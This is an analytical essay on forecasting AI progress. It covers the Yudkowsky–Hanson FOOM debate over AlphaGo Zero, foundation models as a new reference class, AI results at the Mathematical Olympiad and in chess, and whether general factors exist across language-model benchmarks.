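A shared network could reduce N if earlier learning helps with the new task. Lumine 2's training comes to about 75 hours per game, while Agent57 needed the equivalent of 41 years for *Skiing* alone. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Lumine 2 began with a pretrained model and aims to finish games rather than maximise a score. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that pretrained knowledge can replace a great deal of practice.

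So far, the systems that far exceed human players have learned each game separately, while those that can play unseen games are closer to the level of ordinary players. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to an exception, but it was compared with ordinary players, a much lower standard than champions like Carlsen or Ke Jie. Shared networks are good evidence that AI can quickly become competent at a new game, but much weaker evidence of how long it would then take to surpass the best humans.

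## Was AlphaGo Zero evidence about how fast general AI would advance?

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, revived a debate that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had begun on a shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", which he called FOOM. He thought a single AI would improve itself within hours or weeks until it far surpassed everything else in the world. Hanson expected improvements to come from many firms and to spread among them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's view to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

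Hanson agreed that an economy run by AI could grow much faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. He therefore judged progress by the average across domains, while Yudkowsky was mostly interested in a shared ability that would improve performance in many domains at once.

### Yudkowsky's argument

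AlphaGo had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, learned from no human games, and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side:

1. If Hanson is right, AI should advance slowly and one domain at a time, because it needs knowledge that people have accumulated and components from many specialised companies.
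2. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. One laboratory built it, using a simple design.
3. Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, although no program was improving itself.
4. If a system without general intelligence can advance like this, a general one should depend even less on human knowledge and outside components.
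5. So fast, broad gains by a single project are more likely than Hanson thought.

Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero wasn't a general AI, and said he would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He expected the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He replied that people could practise too and still needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days.

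Hanson's supporters could still argue that the real world contains facts that are hard to discover however fast an AI thinks. They would also have to argue that AI can't quickly absorb those facts from people. Yudkowsky called this a "world-wrecking assumption", because he thought the world would end if it were false.

AlphaGo Zero's three days of training, like AlphaZero's few hours of chess training, mostly reflect how quickly computers can generate practice games, so we can learn little from them about domains where practice is slow.

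One commenter on Yudkowsky's post tried to compare the amount of practice instead. If 120 million people had each played two games a day for 60 years, they would have played about 5 trillion games in total, a million times the 5 million the commenter gave for the program. Each person would have played only about 44,000, roughly a hundredth of the program's total. No person reached the program's level, but people who learn from earlier players become very good with far less practice than a program that starts from nothing, so accumulated knowledge seems valuable even in Go. Other commenters added that counting games leaves out how much serious players learn from solving Go problems and discussing games.

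### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered within days:

1. Computer scientists have found many simple, general tools that give superhuman results on particular tasks. For example, computers can sort lists and fit statistical trends far better than people can.
2. All these tools together have come nowhere near human-level general AI.
3. Software with a broad range of abilities usually combines many tools in complicated ways, and its performance depends more on the details than on a few central ideas.
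4. AlphaGo Zero is one more simple tool, and probably not the last one that general AI needs.
5. So its success is little evidence that one team could pull ahead of the rest of the world.

He added that progress averaged over all domains had been slow, and that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates. He had reached this estimate in 2012 by asking AI researchers how far their own areas had advanced in 20 years. If an area had covered 10% of the distance to human level, for instance, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years at the same pace.

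Hanson defended the method in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He argued that researchers who think about AI in general tend to forget the messy details, while those who think about problems they have worked on for 20 years remember every obstacle. This is a good reason to trust the specialists' account of the past, but a weaker one to project the same pace forward. Hanson accepted that past experience would stop being relevant if the tools or incentives changed.

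### How much should one success count?

Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to a large earthquake. A single large earthquake shouldn't much change our estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, because we already expected one occasionally, and each day without one is slight evidence that they are rare.

Suppose, for illustration, that leaps as large as AlphaGo Zero's happen every 5 years on average if Yudkowsky is right, and every 20 years if Hanson is right. A year with such a leap then favours Yudkowsky by almost 4 to 1. But if it was the only leap in 15 years, the whole record favours Hanson by about 2.4 to 1. With a second leap in the same period, the record would favour Yudkowsky by about 1.7 to 1. Hanson agreed that two large leaps in a row would be stronger evidence than one.

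Several commenters thought there had already been more than one such case, since neural networks had also made rapid progress in image recognition and Atari games. These successes are separate signs that neural networks are a general method, but weak evidence that researchers often discover such methods.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggested testing the method on chess. Another commenter doubted that it would work well, because chess rewards fast search more than the slow, careful evaluation of positions that suits Go. AlphaZero beat Stockfish less than two months later. The second commenter then estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish, and that this much extra power might have improved Stockfish by 240 Elo points, enough to explain the result. The estimate is very rough because it treats operations on different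 kinds of chip as equivalent, but it leaves open how much of AlphaZero's advantage came from its design.

AI Impacts considers a related argument, "Awesome AlphaZero". The argument is that if AlphaZero was a sudden leap in the ability to play several games with one system, similar technologies might produce more leaps. AI Impacts points out that nobody may have put much effort into that ability before. It hadn't investigated the question, but said it would expect more leaps around the arrival of general AI if there had been a large leap on a measure people had been trying to improve.

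Hanson also proposed a test of whether AI research was "lumpy", meaning that a few large advances produce most of the progress. In most academic fields, a paper's citation count, divided by the average for its field and year, follows nearly the same distribution. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, citations should be more concentrated in a few papers than in other fields, but Hanson expected that they would not be.

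Hanson himself noticed a serious weakness in the test. Citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance. The best paper of a dull year could then receive as large a share of citations as one that transformed the field, and the test results would look much the same whether progress was steady or lumpy.

### Christiano on neglected domains

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano attributed the leap in Go to a lack of earlier investment. He expected such leaps to become rarer as an industry grows, because many firms are already looking for every improvement.

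He also estimated the size of the leap:

- Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year.
- DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points stronger than the leading program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the old rate.
- It arrived after about 5 years, so it was 11 years ahead of the trend.

Better hardware for playing the games explained at least two of those years, and self-play tends to exaggerate rating differences between strong programs. Christiano settled on a lead of about 10 years. Most of it came after programs had matched the best humans, so he didn't think the first victories over champions broke sharply from the trend. Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen the measure afterwards to make progress look smooth, but Christiano replied that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014.

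Published results may also make progress look more sudden than it was. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the question of how many weaker designs DeepMind tried before the one it announced. Hanson's position doesn't depend on the answer, since he allowed for sudden leaps in narrow technologies.

One reader of the discussion suggested that general AI could still arrive in a leap despite heavy spending, because companies might concentrate on a shallow, profitable kind of intelligence and neglect a deeper kind that makes no money until it is nearly complete.

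### Does generality come from one simple algorithm?

Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger if intelligence is simple. AI Impacts describes the "one algorithm" argument for a sudden leap, which holds that if a technology is simple and valuable, researchers may discover it in a few steps, and each step should bring enormous progress. Supporters point out that evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly. Some also think playing Go may need nearly all the mental operations that other intellectual work does, apart from a way to handle many different contexts.

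If researchers haven't yet found the algorithm, the argument implies that its discovery could cause a leap. If they already have it in deep learning, most of the remaining work may be acquiring enough hardware, which would usually mean gradual progress. AI Impacts found the argument weak because people have invented many simple things and sudden leaps are still rare. The argument would need evidence that intelligence is unusually simple, and that simple inventions tend to cause leaps that historians of technology have missed.

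Hanson thinks the belief in a simple core comes partly from admiring people like the mathematician John von Neumann. He suggests that von Neumann might have been better than others at 100,000 small things, rather than at five central ones as people tend to suppose. Hanson says success in industry and biology usually comes from many small improvements.

Both sides also appealed to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky attributes much of it to a better brain design. Hanson attributes it to culture, which became possible once people were good enough at watching and copying each other. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most tests similar to IQ tests and do better only at learning from others. This supports Hanson,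 though the advantages of a better general brain design might appear only after years of development.

Another commenter applied the same idea to AI. A Go player can work out everything from the rules and the board, but someone who has never been to China knows about it almost entirely from other people. A general AI would also have to learn most facts from others.

On a podcast with Sam Harris, Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson had asked for data on software projects showing that some AI innovations were unusually large and general. In 2019 he added that important design differences between human and other primate brains would influence him. In his reply about AlphaGo Zero, he said the best evidence about how much complexity general intelligence needs would be the complexity of actual broad systems, including artificial ones once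 they existed.

Yudkowsky's post didn't name any result that would count against his view. One commenter suggested that it would be evidence against FOOM if researchers worked hard on networks that rewrite their own design and these networks performed little better.

### What happened next

Large language models became the kind of system that Hanson had been waiting for. Rereading Yudkowsky's post after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo noticed that GPT-3, like AlphaGo Zero, was beating specialised programs with a simple, standard design and a great deal of computing power.

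Yudkowsky made a similar claim in a later discussion with AI researcher Richard Ngo. He said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had expected, while Hanson had expected systems to need separate training for many domains. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) checked the original debate and found no clear prediction by Yudkowsky that simple designs would generalise so well. It scored other predictions as follows.

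| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky |
| Will improvements spread easily between AI projects? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do better algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
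| Can AI do without most accumulated human knowledge? | Yes | No | Unclear |

The result for computing power is the clearest. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. But between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold, while one estimate put the improvement in algorithms at 44-fold. Yudkowsky later said that researchers relied on so much computing power because they weren't clever enough to find better methods. That could be true, but a forecast has to account for how able researchers actually are.

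The verdict on sharing is more disputed. Companies copy each other's designs and training methods, as Hanson predicted. But commenters on the scoring objected that developers usually train each new language model from scratch, and that it is still difficult to transfer what one model has learned directly into another.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about human knowledge. Engineers write very little knowledge into language models by hand, so Hanson's hopes for Cyc failed. But the models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so most of their knowledge is still the accumulated detail he considered essential. AlphaGo Zero was good evidence that learning can replace hand-built knowledge, but poor evidence that AI can do without human knowledge altogether. The success of language models also undermines Yudkowsky's "world-wrecking assumption", since it took them only a few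 years to absorb much of what people had written down.

No project has pulled away from the rest of the world as Yudkowsky feared. Kokotajlo judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its competitors, a large lead for a company, but others caught up. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* credited Yudkowsky with expecting very general designs, and Hanson with expecting huge investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. This seems about right, and it means that generality arrived without the extreme speed Yudkowsky associated with it, since language models took years of growing investment, while AlphaGo Zero took three days to train.

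Hanson's forecast of the date has done much worse. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a large advance but no larger than others in 70 years of computing, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. In a 2023 post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he still expected the economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries", although he thought it would last only about a decade. An average across domains can rise slowly for a long time and then rise quickly once one method works in many of them. The rise in scores from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities is hard to reconcile with centuries of steady progress.

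Those ten abilities cover much less than the whole economy, so Hanson may still be right that some work depends on many small details. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes the gap between tidy tasks and messy real work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by having AI systems manage a real café and a real shop, including dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

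## Did foundation models change the reference class?

AlphaGo could only play Go, however good it became, whereas a better language model is usually better at programming, mathematics and translation together. Many people therefore think chess and Go are the wrong cases to compare with general AI today.

### How a foundation model gets its skills

In the first stage, called pre-training, developers train a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer for each prediction. The text includes textbooks, computer programs and chess commentary, so a network that predicts it well has to learn a good deal about all of them. Pre-training therefore gives the model some ability in many domains.

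Developers then train the same network further on examples of good answers. In domains such as mathematics, they also have it attempt problems many times and reward the attempts a grader accepts. This later training can be broad or target a single skill.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" and described how AI developers came to share more between tasks. From the 1990s they could use one learning algorithm for many applications. After about 2010 they could also use one network design, and with foundation models they began to share the trained network itself. GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a written description, although nobody had trained it to do so. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that an improvement to a shared model can immediately benefit everything built on it, and that a flaw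 spreads the same way. They chose the word "foundation" partly because such a model is incomplete and needs adapting to each use.

In 2023 a group at Microsoft made the stronger claim that an early version of GPT-4 was an early, incomplete form of general AI. They based this on tests in mathematics, programming, medicine and law, reported in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 only 27% on their AGI score, so "incomplete" was right, though a chess program would have scored close to zero.

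### The argument for a new reference class

The argument against using the old crossing times is:

1. Chess and Go took decades partly because people had to develop methods for each game separately.
2. A foundation model improves in many domains each time developers train a better version.
3. So the time that chess and Go took is a poor guide to how long other domains will take.

This removes a reason to expect slow progress without giving a reason to expect fast progress. A forecaster who uses foundation models as the reference class has only a few years of data. The leading companies also use similar methods, so their models, like AlphaZero's three games, are closer to one case than to several.

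Foundation models matter most because they bring the dates when AI reaches a given level of performance in different domains closer together, so average capability can rise faster. How much closer depends on how much work each domain still needs.

Suppose building the shared model takes 2 years, and five specialist teams then adapt it to 100 domains. If each domain takes a team 2 months, the whole project takes a little over 5 years. If each domain takes a year, the project takes 22 years. Without a shared model, at 26 months per domain, the five teams would need 43 years. This hypothetical example shows why critics concentrate on the training each domain needs after pre-training.

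### Specialised and general systems at the Mathematical Olympiad

Specialised systems and general language models have both attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the two can be compared within one domain. Contestants, who must be under 20, write proofs for six problems worth 7 points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the two specialised systems the company entered that year. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Its developers used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and learned from each one that passed the check, using AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It continued training during the contest on variations of the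 contest problems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry and solved its problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language.

A year later Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini that read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 |
| Type | Specialised | General language model with extra training in mathematics | Language model |
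| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 42 |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for the others | Within the human time limit | Within a deadline set after the human contest |
| Human help with the problems | Experts translated them into formal language | General hints, but no translation | None allowed during the test |

The score of 28 in 2024 was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. OpenAI's language model also scored 35 in 2025, and Willison notes that it solved the same five problems as Gemini. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the model with the perfect score was the lightest in its family. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched that score, according to *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026).

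The general approach overtook the specialised one within a year and removed the need for experts to translate the problems. The gain in speed is harder to judge because Deep Think explores many possible solutions in parallel, so its running time understates how much computing it used.

The two approaches also overlapped. AlphaProof started from a pre-trained language model, and Gemini received special preparation for mathematics. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, gave it access to a selection of good solutions, and added advice on Olympiad problems to its instructions. The 2025 result shows that a general model can reach this level without a formal language, but not that general progress alone produced its mathematical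 skill.

Later results suggest that the preparation was useful beyond one contest. Two months after the Olympiad, a version of the same model reached gold-medal level in the final of a university programming contest. In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) say this result built directly on the Olympiad work. In 2026 an investor gave that year's Olympiad problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom Math, and InternetUA reports that all four scored 42, a perfect score. By then, this no longer required a project like Google DeepMind's in 2024.

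AI went from silver-medal level to a perfect score at the mathematical Olympiad in two years, while chess programs took about 16 years to go from a typical professional's rating to Carlsen's. The comparison is loose, because Olympiad contestants are teenagers rather than the best mathematicians and Olympiad scores have a ceiling. It is still some evidence that general models can cross the upper part of a human range much faster than chess programs did, at least in a domain where answers can be checked and that companies are trying hard to master.

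### Language models at chess

Chess is an example of a domain that gets less of this attention. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was the only language model tested that did better than the average Chess.com player, who has a rating of about 611. By October 2026, the best general models in a new test played like strong amateurs. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games against chess programs and estimated its rating on the scale of a different site, Lichess.

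| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Median FIDE master (a title below grandmaster) | 2470 |
| QUEEN, a small language model trained for chess | 2697 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |

By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 5% against the median grandmaster. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, but these would have to improve enormously to match the specialised programs. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero in April 2026. Those ratings come from a separate list for chess programs, so the two scales can't be compared directly, but both programs are far stronger than any person.

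QUEEN, a chess-playing language model, has about a thousandth as many parameters as the leading general models, but has an expected score of 95% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its strength comes from specialised chess software. Bhaskar and colleagues built it by connecting a small language model to a network from the chess engine Leela, then teaching it to answer questions about the board using what that network had already learned. At that stage QUEEN was rated 1782, while a version without the Leela network had an estimated rating of 514. In seven further rounds of training, QUEEN explained the positions that would follow its best candidate moves, then learned from a combined explanation after another engine, Stockfish, had helped to remove mistakes. This raised its rating to 2697.

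*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports a similar contrast. A Llama language model trained on chess reached a rating of about 2630, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had an estimated rating of about 1750. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old general model, yet its estimated rating is far above what most newer models reached in *LLM CHESS*. The tests and scales differ, but general models don't seem to have improved steadily at chess as they improved at other things.

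Other games give a mixed picture too. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, had leading models from early 2026 play one another at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of deception and persuasion. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but lost money over 180,000 hands of poker. GPT-5.2 won the most at poker and came fourth in chess. A model's general quality clearly didn't settle how well it played a particular game. (Whether abilities rise together across a wide range of tests is a separate question.)

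All this supports the critics, but chess is an unusual case. Companies have little reason to make a language model superhuman at chess when anyone can download Stockfish, and a model allowed to run Stockfish can already play superhuman chess. The ratings are more useful as an estimate of how far general models get in a domain that isn't a priority. At present, these models seem to play well above the level of the average player but well below that of the best.

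General models reached even that level quickly by historical standards. A version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, couldn't finish a game against the weakest setting of Stockfish because it kept making illegal moves. Seven years later, general models played like strong amateurs. Lichess ratings for titled players run roughly 200 points above their official ones, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2201 may correspond to about 2000. Specialised programs, improving by an average of 43 points a year, needed about 28 years to get from beginner level to 2000. But general models had better hardware and an enormous supply of recorded games and chess writing, so their architecture doesn't fully explain their faster progress.

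### Physical work

Pre-training also helps much less with skills that the internet barely records, such as the movements a plumber makes. In 2022, Gato still often failed at a slightly different block-stacking task after hundreds of demonstrations. Robotics has improved since then, but developers still can't download physical experience the way they download text.

None of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score is physical, so the score's rapid rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 doesn't measure progress in physical work. If general capability includes everything people do, foundation models have so far changed the reference class for only part of it.

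### Yudkowsky's chart after GPT-4

Many readers took Yudkowsky's chart to imply that AI would get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's very quickly. In 2025 a user on X wrote that recent years had proved the chart completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism. He added that this stretch was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024.

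Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, posted the reply for discussion. He had considered the chart the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being wrong about AI, and thought they had never publicly acknowledged this. Another participant objected that the original essay was about how small the differences between people are compared with the possible differences between minds. Shlegeris agreed and called his own reading sloppy. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris he had nothing to take back, because the admission really was about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein.

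Yudkowsky therefore conceded only a point about time, not that there is little room for intelligence above Einstein's level. The slow progress since GPT-4 isn't evidence for that claim either.

He also mentioned winning a clear bet on the subject, apparently one with Christiano about whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had given this a chance of at least 16% and Christiano about 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by roughly two to one. It is some evidence about when AI would reach a high level in mathematics, but little evidence about how long AI takes to cross the whole human range.

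The chart does better if we judge it by proportions. It implies that AI should take much longer to reach the village idiot's level than to get from there to Einstein's. AI research began in the 1950s and took almost 70 years to reach the village idiot's level with GPT-4o, so the chart would fit quite well if reaching Einstein's level took another five. In chess the proportions were the other way round, with a few years before beginner level and 49 years after it. But the result for language models depends on the starting date. The first GPT model appeared in 2018, which leaves six years before the village idiot's level and more than two years since. Counted that way, the human range takes up a substantial part of the total time.

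It is also unclear where current models belong on a single line. The research proofs of 2026 suggest that AI went from ordinary ability in mathematics to the level of the best people in two or three years, which is far slower than a forecast of one day but far faster than the same progress in chess. The same models may still lack abilities that almost every adult has. One participant in the discussion said that models were below the village idiot in some respects and past Einstein in others, and the chart cannot show such a jagged profile.

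Some participants tried to explain the slower crossing while still holding that human brains are nearly alike. One suggestion was that models learn by imitation. The internet contains a vast amount of writing by ordinary people and very little by people like Einstein, so pre-training quickly takes a model to ordinary ability, and further progress is harder. AI that learned in another way might then cross the range quickly. On this theory, progress should slow near human level, but another participant replied that the length of the tasks models can complete had been growing at least as fast since GPT-4 as before it.

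Another suggestion was that models use huge amounts of knowledge to make up for mediocre intelligence. They need far more examples than people do, and adding knowledge improves performance only gradually. This was plausible in 2025, but GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 counts against it, because those games are unfamiliar and Astra usually needed fewer actions than people did.

Finally, some people doubted that language models have the relevant kind of intelligence. If they are right, the chart remains untested, but its defenders would need to say in advance which system would count as a test.

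### Which old cases are still useful?

Chess is still good evidence that similar brains can perform at very different levels, and that AI can remain within that range for a long time. But the chess figure of 49 years is now a poor forecast for a domain with plenty of text and a reliable grader, as the Olympiad shows.

AlphaZero has become more relevant because developers combined its learning algorithm with a pre-trained model to make AlphaProof. It suggests how quickly skill can rise once a system has a large supply of problems and an automatic way to check its answers. KataGo's defeats still show that a system can beat the best humans and yet fail in ways a beginner would not, and pre-training does not rule this out.

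Driving is probably the best of the older comparisons for physical work, since self-driving cars also had to learn from limited experience and meet a high safety standard. This comparison matters most if general capability is defined by the weakest domain. The last domains to reach the required level will tend to be those where pre-training helps least, so for them the slow cases from before foundation models may still belong in the reference class.

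## Do AI abilities in different domains rise together?

Each new foundation model tends to be better than the last in many domains at once, so AI might reach human level in those domains at about the same time. Researchers have tested part of this idea and found that the models that do best on one test usually also do best on others. But models can rank in the same order in two domains even if AI is far above human level in one and far below it in the other. To predict when AI will reach human level in each domain, we also need to know how good it already is there and how fast it is improving.

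### How to extract a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed that one general factor was responsible. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Researchers can look for one in AI by treating models as the people taking the tests. Suppose four models take three tests:

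| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 |

One common method, principal component analysis, has four steps:

1. Put the tests on one scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Here every test has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 22.4, so a score of 80 becomes 1.34.
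2. Calculate the correlations. Mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other tests, while programming and science have a correlation of 0.6.
3. Find the weighted sum of the scaled scores that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The weights here are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 for each of the others. Models A to D then have general scores of −1.82, −1.28, 1.28 and 1.82.
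4. Divide the variance of the general scores, 2.47, by the total variance of the three scaled tests, which is 3. The general factor accounts for 82% of the variance.

For K tests with an average correlation of r, the share is roughly

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

In principal component analysis, the first component accounts for 25% of the variation in scores even when four tests are unrelated, and chance can push that share much higher when there are only a few models. Many researchers prefer factor analysis, which first sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test, such as its format, and gives a share close to the average correlation between tests. With four tests and an average correlation of 0.6, principal component analysis gives 70% and factor analysis about 60%, so results from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

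### General factors in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024) applied factor analysis to 591 language models' scores on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports one that accounted for 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60%, so a single dimension captures more of the differences among language models than among people.

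Ilić and Gignac thought the factor resembled acquired knowledge and found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems, so they didn't conclude that the models were generally intelligent.

Krakauer used principal component analysis to see whether the factor had changed over time. The four tests covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

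| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 every company was building larger models and training them on more data, which improved all abilities together. Companies then began to specialise, for example in reasoning or programming.

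This is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it. To check for chance results, Krakauer repeatedly shuffled each test's scores among the seven models of the third period, which removes any real relationship between the tests. The first component still reached 64% or more in one shuffle out of 20. A figure of 64% from four models is therefore compatible with a fairly strong general factor or with none. The best models were also close to full marks on some of the older tests by then, and once every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are largely noise.

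The best evidence for a decline comes from comparing the second period with the third after adding a fifth test, of PhD-level science questions. The share fell from 92% to 77%, but each period includes only seven models, so one unusual model could have a large effect.

Krakauer also argues that models trade abilities off against each other, because the correlations between tests become mostly negative once the general factor is removed. These negative correlations are mostly a product of the calculation. Removing the general factor leaves a model's performance on each test relative to its own general level, and these relative strengths and weaknesses have to cancel out. With five equally weighted tests, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24. The pattern among these correlations is more informative. Models that were unusually good at competition mathematics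 for their general level also tended to be unusually good at PhD-level science, with a correlation of 0.59.

### Why one factor need not be one ability

A general factor may appear simply because the sample includes both old and new models. GPT-5 does better than GPT-3 at almost everything, so including both will make scores on any two tests correlate, even if the tests have nothing else in common. Epoch AI warns of this in its own data. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains some of the general factor but not most of it.

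Model size has a similar effect, because models with more parameters usually score higher on everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of puzzle. The average correlation between scores on different kinds of puzzle was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters.

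Construct validity means that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) explains one view of this, in which the ability must cause the scores, just as a table's length causes the reading on a ruler. By that standard, a general factor measures general ability only if general ability causes the scores. Kearns thinks it often doesn't. An ordinary factor analysis of the puzzles produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the puzzles' shared variance, and models' scores on it tracked their size. Kearns then built a statistical model that allowed for size and for the S-shaped relationship between ability and scores. The dominant factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 36%, and a smaller one with 14%.

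Kearns concludes that the single factor was an illusion caused by size. But using the S-shaped curve without adjusting for size split the factor almost the same way (41%, 37% and 14%). The result shows that the number of factors depends on how one models the scores, but it is weaker evidence that size was responsible.

It may not matter much to a forecaster whether the factor simply reflects model size. If larger models are better at everything, abilities will rise together as long as developers keep making models larger. Abilities may stop rising together once developers get most of their gains by training models for particular tasks.

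Tests can also be correlated because they require some of the same skills. For instance, a science exam and a programming test both require a model to read instructions carefully. Haznitrama and colleagues suspect that many benchmarks measure much the same thing, so they adapted three tests that psychologists use to study particular mental functions. One was Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. Models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. The study covered only ten models, but it is some evidence that a broader set of tests would produce a weaker general factor.

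The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that shared skills could produce a general factor without any general ability. If there are 100 unrelated skills and each test depends on a random 60 of them, any two tests share 36 skills on average, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6. The first principal component of four such tests would account for about 70% of the variance in scores, close to what researchers find in language models. Hanson similarly suggests that von Neumann was better than others at 100,000 small things rather than at a few central ones.

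If an AI model's performance depends on a single general ability, improving that ability should help in every domain. If it depends on many small skills instead, progress spreads only to domains that use the skills that improved, and a job like plumbing may use few of the skills behind exam results. Finding out which is right takes experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in another, because correlations can't settle the question.

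In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks that look alike could belong to different factors. For example, difficult physics questions went with reasoning, while trivia questions went with finding evidence in long documents. But the number eight partly reflects the researchers' rules for deciding how many factors to keep. One rule was to keep every factor that explains more variance than a single test does, and statisticians have long objected that this keeps too many.

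### What a single score leaves out

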